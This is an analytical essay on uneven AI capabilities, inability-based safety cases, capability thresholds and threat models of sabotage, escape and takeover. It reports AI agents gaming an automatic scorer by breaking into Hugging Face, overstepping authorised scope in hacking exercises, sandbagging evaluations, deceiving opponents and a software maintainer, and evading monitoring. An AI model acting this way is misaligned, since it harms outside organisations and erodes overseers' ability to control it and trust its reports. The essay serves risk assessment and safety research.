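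The AI doesn't have to be better than she is. If it did its two tasks at only 0.7, the project would still keep about 23%, because her extra care elsewhere would more than make up for the worse code. But the gain depends on the AI freeing up her time. If it worked at 0.95 but checking its work took up every hour it saved, the project would keep about 30% instead of 42%.

Suppose the same AI replaces the researcher altogether. It still scores 0.95 on engineering and debugging, but only 0.4 on the other five tasks, so the project keeps less than 1% of its value. When the AI is an assistant, the researcher fills the gaps, so each task the AI does well adds something. As a replacement, it has to supply every necessary skill itself, so its weakest skills limit what it can achieve.

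An AI replacement could make many attempts for the price of one human project, which would help if somebody could recognise the best attempt. Kirgis and colleagues' results don't show whether AI reviewers could do this. The reviewers kept rejecting bad papers but were given no good ones, so they might reject everything.

### A series of boundaries

The minimum capability an AI needs to be useful for alignment research therefore depends on the task, and an uneven system can exceed that minimum for one task while falling well short of it for another.

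| Role | What the AI has to do | What people still do | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Write code, run and debug experiments | Choose, design and interpret the research | In daily use |
| Optimiser | Find methods that improve a chosen measure | Choose the measure and look for side effects | Works on ten known faults, mostly in small models |
| Project researcher | Answer an open question | Choose the question and judge the answer | The original authors rejected both of Claude Opus 4.8's papers |
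| Replacement | Choose the questions and do the conceptual work too | Supervise, at most | No demonstration yet |

Companies describe similar stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares them to a career. A junior employee fixes a button reported as broken, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has, by its own assessment, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated researcher that can set its own questions.

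The imaginary coder at (9, 2), with excellent coding and poor strategic reasoning, could be a very good assistant and probably a good optimiser. The next two roles require the ability to notice when a project is failing and decide what would be worth doing instead, and strong coding skills can't provide that.

A developer who counts AI as useful only once it can fully replace human researchers will set the lower edge of the useful range too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which in METR's view overlooks how much AI could speed up AI research before automating all of it. AI could likewise speed up alignment research before automating all of it. But an assistant that doubles the pace of code-heavy experiments may do almost nothing for conceptual work, so a single speed-up figure can hide the part of the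 field that is falling behind.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humanity could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, and if the upper edge of the range is the point where AI could take control, AI would be able to fully replace human alignment researchers by the time it reached that edge. Carlsmith's expectation is plausible for a system that is good at everything, but less certain for an uneven one, which might be good enough at hacking and strategy to escape its developers while still being unable to tell a sound philosophical argument from a poor one.

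## Which capabilities make a system catastrophically dangerous?

To find out whether a system has reached the upper edge, a developer has to assess what it could do on each route to catastrophe. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow each one. This is close to the rule that a system is only as dangerous as its weakest required capability on its best route. The rule works only if the list of routes is complete and every capability listed for each route is necessary.

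### Routes to catastrophe

People might misuse a system, or a misaligned system might act against its developers. For the second danger, Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities, including carrying out long plans, deceiving people, predicting what they believe and want, and making copies of itself. They report that experts disagree about which combination would be enough. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates three things a misaligned system might do: sabotage its developer from inside, escape, and take over. The table draws on all three accounts.

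| Route | Capabilities the AI needs | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for a biological attack | Knowledge of biology, solving practical problems, clear explanation | A person with the intent, materials and manual skill |
| Misuse for a cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and planning if the attacker can't plan | A person who gets past the model's safeguards |
| Sabotage from inside a developer | Coding and research skill, situational awareness, hiding the damage | Access to important code or safety research |
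| Escape from the developer's control | Hacking, situational awareness, evading monitoring, keeping copies running | Gaps in security, computing power elsewhere |
| Takeover | Strategic reasoning, deception, coordination between many copies | Control of industry, robots or armed force |

Hacking ability matters on several of these routes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill could cause severe harm: criminals could use the model, or the model could attack systems without being asked. A model acting alone also has to plan the attack, which a criminal could otherwise do for it.

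The last column matters because a developer can sometimes block a route without weakening the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Takeover seems to require the most ability, but how much depends on what people have already handed over to AI systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt lists several ways it could happen. Two require abilities far beyond any human's, either to invent decisive new technology or to out-plan and manipulate everyone, though he isn't sure manipulation that powerful is possible. Others require less ability. Governments might build large robot armies that AI systems then use against them, or AI systems might sabotage alignment research and wait while people gladly put them in charge of more and more industry. He thinks this last route may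 be the most plausible. If so, a system could cross the upper edge of the manageable range without improving, because people had come to rely on it more.

### Why misalignment risk rises with capability

Greenblatt gives three reasons why more capable systems pose more risk from misalignment. They are more likely to be scheming, partly because they can do more reasoning that people cannot read, and partly because he expects developers to increasingly rely on training methods that make misalignment more likely. Companies will also use them more, give them more access and check less of their work, because doing so is productive. Finally, they are better at whatever a misaligned system might attempt, such as slowly weakening a company's computer security.

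Because these factors multiply, risk can rise quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is scheming, a 10% chance that a scheming system gets a serious opportunity, and a 10% chance that it succeeds given that opportunity. The overall risk is 0.1%. If all three chances double for the next model, the risk rises to 0.8%, eight times as high.

Coding ability alone can give a misaligned AI more opportunities to cause harm. A company will probably give an AI that is excellent at programming wide access to its code, even if the AI plans badly. Progress towards the lower edge of the range, where AI becomes useful for alignment research, can therefore increase the access that a misaligned AI would need.

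Greenblatt also gives personal estimates, which he calls very uncertain. He guesses that the risk from AIs that make AI research three times as fast is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess rises to 5% for AIs that make it ten times as fast, and to 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully. "As bad as" means that someone should be willing to trade one risk for the other, so the figures can also cover harms short of takeover. He assumes that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons.

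On these guesses, the risk rises twentyfold while the speed-up rises a little more than threefold. The range has no sharp upper edge, so where it ends depends on how much risk people will accept. If risk follows a smooth power curve between speed-ups of 3 and 10 times, a developer that accepts the equivalent of a 1% chance of takeover should stop at AIs that speed up research about five times. Better safeguards would raise that limit, but counting misuse could lower it, because Greenblatt's figures cover only misalignment.

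Developers may already be approaching the start of this curve. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic put the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. However, METR and Greenblatt may measure the speed-up differently.

Greenblatt expects scheming to become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall risk gets as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. Developers would then have to get alignment research from systems they couldn't fully trust but that were still unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He is less confident of this order if models keep reasoning in text that people can read, because scheming might then become plausible only once systems were already very capable.

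### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is a good test of the weakest-link view, because language models can provide a lot of biological knowledge but can't do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models without safety filters (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though they worked with a harmless virus.

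Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial provides no evidence of a difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could explain that gap too.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though hardly anyone finished.

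The weakest-link view plausibly explains this result, since better help with the easier steps does little if people still get stuck on the hardest one. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Novices may not have known enough to spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

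The trial is too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. Because so few participants completed it, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

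Participants worked mostly with mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems make fewer errors in biology and may come with better tools. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests didn't make novices competent in 2025, but weak evidence about what novices could do with late-2026 models.

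Experts can fill gaps that novices can't. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, teams that included specialists worked with the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Novices may be limited most by their manual skill and ability to spot errors, and experts by the model's scientific judgement, unless they can provide that judgement themselves.

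### Arguing from what a system cannot do

A system can't cause a catastrophe if every way of causing one requires a capability it lacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an inability argument. It distinguishes this from arguments that a system with dangerous capabilities is still safe because people can control it or have good reason to trust it.

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They argued that to cause severe harm inside the company, a misaligned AI would need at least basic situational awareness and the stealth to avoid or defeat oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. They tested the model on stand-in tasks and concluded that it didn't have enough of both.

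If a catastrophe requires two capabilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. But the second requirement adds less protection when the capabilities rise together, as they tend to. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a model has enough stealth and a 60% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If the two were unrelated, the chance that it had both would be 6%. If every model with enough stealth also had enough situational awareness, the chance would be 10%, and the second requirement would add no protection.

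Models' lack of situational awareness is already becoming a poor safeguard to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Recognising a test is easier than understanding a company well enough to sabotage it, but both are part of situational awareness.

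The evidence that models lacked stealth was stronger, at least at the start of 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that models had disabled simulated monitoring in laboratory tests and lied about it afterwards, but usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

Google has since become more cautious. Its April 2026 framework added a warning level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth to get past basic oversight, a much lower threshold than matching the stealth of the most skilled humans. Google says it will regularly assess the risk from misalignment in models that reach this level, including the risk from using them inside the company.

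*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) presents a safety argument for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. It includes a section on inability but anticipates that any future version would drop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it adds separate arguments that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. As models improve, inability is becoming only one part of the case for safety.

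### How an inability argument can fail

An inability argument can fail because a system may be able to cause harm without the capability it lacks. The reviewers of Phuong and colleagues' argument looked for severe harms that had happened without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, because the errors reached important systems through ordinary channels.

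These cases show that access can sometimes replace stealth, but not that it could do so in a catastrophe. Knight Capital's loss was below $1 billion, which the reviewers use as one of their measures of severe harm. A catastrophe might take longer or require several steps, which would give people more chances to notice and intervene. Still, Phuong and colleagues' claim that human employees can't cause severe harm under normal oversight looks too strong, and their argument for top human-level stealth depends on that claim.

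The reviewers also describe a route to catastrophe that involves two generations of models. A current model, or staff who rely on it too much, could weaken a company's safeguards, and a more capable successor could later exploit the weakness. The first model might never be able to cause a catastrophe itself, yet still lower the capability level at which its successor stops being manageable.

An argument about a model alone can also fail when people or other software supply a capability the model lacks. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Phuong and colleagues' claims covered just the language model or also the tools, memory and other software around it. This matters a lot because changing only the software removed most of GPT-6 Astra's remaining weakness on ARC-AGI-3. People can also supply missing capabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible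 biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This doesn't establish that the scientists intended to make weapons, but they wouldn't have needed Claude to teach them basic laboratory work.

Developers may also close the gap themselves. The reviewers note that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a product more useful. For example, a model that understands which computer it is working on can fix problems there more easily. A developer that relies on a model lacking such an ability for safety will probably be trying to add that ability to the next model.

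Finally, the model may have the capability but deliberately do badly on the test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which some models scored lower after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test always reveals the ability unless the model hides it. If models never hide it, a low score rules the ability out. If models that have it hide it half the time, a low score still leaves about an 11% chance that the model has it:

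0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 0.11.

Tests of stealth and situational awareness are especially vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, because a model would use those same abilities to fake a low score. These tests can therefore be most misleading about the models that developers most need to identify.

Tests of how models *tend* to behave have a similar problem. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and that reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised the tests, and usually behaved more safely when they did. Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, broke out of a weakened test environment less often than its predecessors, in 3.1% of scenarios compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is encouraging evidence about how Mythos 5.2 tends to behave,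 but the model may still be capable of breaking out.

### Thresholds set one domain at a time

AI companies consider the upper edge separately in domains such as biology and hacking, and set capability thresholds for each. The table compares three of them.

| Threshold | What a model has to be able to do | The developer's judgement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra reaches it |
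| Anthropic, CB-1 (chemical and biological) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known types of weapon | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 count as having reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (chemical and biological) | Replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 don't reach it |

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI still released it two days later. *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections first. In one set of attempts to bypass its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other software to detect misuse and restricts access to the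 most advanced features.

The upper edge depends on existing safeguards, so a system can reach a threshold without reaching the edge. If OpenAI's safeguards work as well as it believes, Astra is still below the edge on the cyber route, but it might not be if somebody stole the model and removed the safeguards.

CB-1 concerns people much like the volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial, most of whom were undergraduates with little biology experience. In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic says it *treats* the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and it applied the same protections to Sonnet 5.5 in September. This doesn't contradict the trial, which tested much older models and couldn't rule out a sizeable benefit even from those.

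CB-2 is harder to judge. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered models that help expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires a model to replace the rarest experts through the whole process. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face, a model could help a skilled team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

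Deciding whether a model reaches CB-2 also relies heavily on judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work, and that its newest automated test for this threshold dates from May. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its conclusion.

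### When moderate capabilities combine

Suppose a developer tests models separately on biology, hacking, deception and planning, and an alarm goes off if a model scores 7 or more out of 10 on any of them. Suppose also that one route to catastrophe requires at least 5 on all four. A model that scores 6 on all four could follow that route without setting off the alarm, while the alarm would go off for a model that scores 8 on biology and 1 on the rest, even though it couldn't follow the route.

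Separate thresholds therefore work better for jagged systems than for even ones. A jagged system will probably cross one threshold before it has all the capabilities needed for a route that requires many. If developers then fix its weaknesses, it may become more dangerous without crossing another threshold. Lower thresholds would catch the even model, but they would also cause many more false alarms. At a threshold of 5, a model with excellent biology skills but no others would look as worrying as one that could follow the whole route.

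Companies do account for some combinations of capabilities. Google sets a warning level for stealth and situational awareness together, and says it considers general abilities such as reasoning and tool use when it assesses each domain. It also treats the ability to do AI research as something that could increase several other risks. OpenAI's Critical level includes carrying out a whole attack given a general goal, which takes planning as well as technical skill.

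The reviewers of Phuong and colleagues' argument note that Google has separate thresholds for misuse and misalignment, but none for cases that involve both. For instance, a criminal might remove the safeguards from a model that was also pursuing its own goals. The reviewers also mention harm from simple mistakes and from many AI systems interacting. It may be harder to set thresholds for these harms because they depend less on what any one model can do.

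Small risks also add up. If a company accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe in each of four independent domains, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

A company could meet its standard in every domain and still take a total risk that it would have rejected.

Routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of are the hardest to cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks, because it describes no procedure for finding new kinds of danger before release. Google says it continues to look for other domains where its models could cause severe harm. Even for known dangers, Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand well, which makes it hard to tell when a system has crossed a threshold.

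Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing as much of a route as they safely can, with the people and tools it would involve, instead of adding up scores from separate tests. Hong and colleagues' trial did this for part of one route, but it took eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before it ended.

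## Does weak strategic reasoning keep a strong coding system manageable?

The imaginary coder at (9, 2) plans too badly to use its coding skill for a catastrophe, so it stays below the upper edge on any route it has to follow alone. Hopes that real AI systems are still manageable often rest on the same idea. That idea is right only if the newest models are still poor strategists and a poor strategist has no other way to do catastrophic damage.

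### Four abilities in one

Strategic reasoning has at least four parts, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Long-term planning means choosing steps whose benefits come only much later. Modelling opponents means inferring what others know and want, and predicting what they will do. Concealment means hiding a plan from anyone who might interfere, and recovery means noticing that a plan has failed and finding a better one.

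Different kinds of harm require different parts of strategic reasoning. An accountant who steals from her employer for ten years needs all four. A hacker who attacks an unmonitored network needs planning and recovery but very little concealment, and no opponent reacts to what he does.

### Long plans and setbacks

The newest models no longer plan badly on technical work. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Each model's one objective was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and it had to work out everything else itself. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older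 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

These jobs took a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). When the models met an obstacle, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier simulated networks.

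That is a much better record of recovery than in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where an agent soon gave up on a research question and never tried a new approach. The difference may be due partly to newer models and partly to the task. An attack on a network gives clear feedback about whether the model has got in, but on an open research question the model has to judge whether a failed approach deserves another try.

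Zero Energy shows much less about opponents, because the network had automatic protection but no person or AI responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

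Running a business would test how well a model plans when other people react to what it does, but there is little evidence from such tests. Anthropic's vending-machine trial used an older Claude model, and Mollick's business plan had not been launched, so neither shows how the newest models would do against real competitors.

### Predicting opponents and misleading them

Simulated crises test the other parts of strategic reasoning more directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose its real one. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

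The models chose from a list of actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. The table shows each model's record against the other two and its average forecast error in games without a deadline.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Average forecast error | Actions that matched its announcements |
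|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 points | 72–75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 points | 72–75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 points | 50% |

Errors of this size are fairly small on Payne's scale, where 400 points separate the first use of tactical nuclear weapons from the threat of a strategic strike. The models also misled each other without being told to. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its actions, and its opponents never adapted.

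The models learned their opponents' habits but failed to work out how a deadline would change what those opponents had to lose. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game. When it faced certain defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated suddenly and usually won, partly because its opponents still expected restraint. In one game, Claude held a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12, took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2 was weakening, and lost. Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, but then predicted no strike.

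The models were also poor at recovering from setbacks. Eight of the available actions involved some concession, and no model ever chose one, however badly it was losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 correctly stated that its forecasts weren't improving but kept making the same mistakes.

Results from other games are also mixed. Payne describes a 2025 study of nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did disastrously as a result, while Claude adapted. An AI system had already negotiated impressively by 2022 in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. But a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts and took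 little account of differences between opponents.

Payne's results have limits too. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in behaviour. The models played only against each other, so we can't tell from their records how they would do against people. Prunty and colleagues also warn that a model may pass a test of understanding other minds by matching patterns from its training data, in which case the skill may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. That could be true of Payne's games, because people have written a great deal about nuclear crises.

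All three models are also older than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The newest systems can therefore no longer be called weak at strategy on long technical jobs, though it is unclear whether they are still weak at it in conflicts with people. There is still no good evidence that any model can outwit attentive opponents for months while hiding what it is doing.

### The specialist and the golem

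Weak strategic reasoning may not make a system safer. Morris and colleagues describe two opposite ways in which uneven abilities could affect safety. In one, a very uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out complicated plans across several fields, so it depends on people to fill its gaps. People would probably also watch it more closely. Morris and colleagues argue that such a system is less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities, because complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill.

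They call the opposite danger the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system with superhuman skill in one field but little common sense may pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. If a hospital told such a system to cut computing costs, the system might quickly and competently delete the backups of patient records.

The two arguments concern different harms, so both can be true of the same system. Poor judgement makes a system less able to plan an escape but more likely to cause an accident. A developer who improves the system's judgement to prevent accidents may therefore remove an obstacle to escape.

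Morris and colleagues offer these as arguments and say that researchers still need to study how jaggedness relates to real risks. The argument about specialists is the weaker of the two, because it holds only if people alone can fill the system's gaps, and other copies of the system might fill some of them.

### Copies and speed in place of plans

Planning matters most when mistakes have serious consequences, as in chess, where a player can't take a move back. An AI system that can make thousands of attempts with little effort or risk is often more like someone trying keys in a lock, who needs patience more than foresight.

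A weak planner that gets each step of a ten-step job right half the time would finish on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts if it had to start again after every mistake. If it could save its progress, it would need about two tries per step, or 20 in total. Copies that share their results can save progress for one another, because once one finds a way past a step, the others don't have to search for it.

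Trial and error can make up for weak strategic reasoning only if the system can recognise a successful step and a failed attempt leaves the situation unchanged. Attacks on software often meet both conditions. Negotiations usually don't, since a failed bluff changes what the other side will believe next time. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may all fail at the same step.

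A common-sense reply is that poor planners are easier to notice. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that it alerts the defenders instead, and assume that the first alert ends the whole campaign. The chance of succeeding before anyone notices is then

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

With *p* at 0.5% and *q* at 2%, the chance is 20%, and adding more copies doesn't raise it. If the system's failures are harder to notice, so that *q* is only 0.1%, the chance rises to 83%. On this reasoning, a clumsy system stays manageable however many copies are running.

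But defenders rarely react at once. If they need a day to respond, and the copies make 300 attempts in that day, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

Speed and numbers can make up for poor planning when copies of an AI system act faster than people respond. How manageable such a system is depends on how quickly defenders react as well as on the system itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

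An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both sides of this argument. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages anyway. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

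Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and their apparent aim was only to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Working as a group made up for some of what each agent lacked. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce information for the rest of the group.

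The group was also wasteful. Agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict, and during the week that METR examined, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. METR believes OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat. If that's right, hundreds of skilled agents broke into a real company to get around a check that wasn't running, which is very close to what Morris and colleagues mean by a golem.

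Agents that plan poorly may be easier to notice, but somebody has to be watching and ready to act. Nobody stopped this group in time, although it sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

METR's account of the teamwork relies heavily on AI agents to read the records, because its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long records to study. METR warns that the agents it used made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

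### Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI had an incident of its own in the same month, during a hacking exercise with seven models. It had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, across nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

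In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. Schneier (2026) reports in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that Mythos 5 didn't solve its task in any of the runs where it overstepped. Schneier attributes this to alert people, the platforms' defences and limits on how long the agents could run.

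This case only weakly supports the view that poor planners get caught. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped everything within an hour. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. One agent also left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used, another example of copies saving progress for each other.

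In September, AISI reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra that it had run in a simulation before the model's release, again without the filters that normally block hacking. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

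These percentages reflect both willingness and skill, because a run counts only if the model tries the attack and finishes it. GPT-6 Astra may have tried more often than Sol, or succeeded more often when it tried. AISI's main worry about the results is that the model may have realised it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Some of the attacks look more like bad judgement than cunning. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. It occasionally completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to a listed, local part of the simulation.

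OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be right, since a model may stay within scope in ordinary office work but exceed it in a difficult hacking exercise with its filters off. Hacking exercises do seem to prompt this behaviour. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on them tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

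### How far a break-in is from a takeover

The summer's incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can do serious harm without a long-term plan. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Help Net Security reports that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, and that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal. In the Hugging Face case, at least, the harm came from a narrow goal, strong technical skill and persistence, so a developer can't assume that a system is harmless because it plans badly.

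None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and none tested whether AI systems could take over, which would require them to keep what they had gained while people tried to take it back. The Hugging Face campaign faded once many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that the group still depended on computing power from OpenAI. This fits Morris and colleagues' picture of the dependent specialist. But OpenAI reports that agents got further into its own systems between 13 and 19 July, a period that METR didn't investigate.

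Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a more worrying conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in a personal capacity. She accepts that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. But she feels that, compared with the cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to a full takeover. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

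In Cotra's scenario, the hidden group could start without a grand plan. It could recruit each new, more capable model, weaken the company's monitoring and wait as people handed over more of their work. Her "halfway" is an impression of how quickly the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness had grown, not a measure of what they can do. The remaining half may also be harder, because the agents would have to stay hidden for months from people looking for them.

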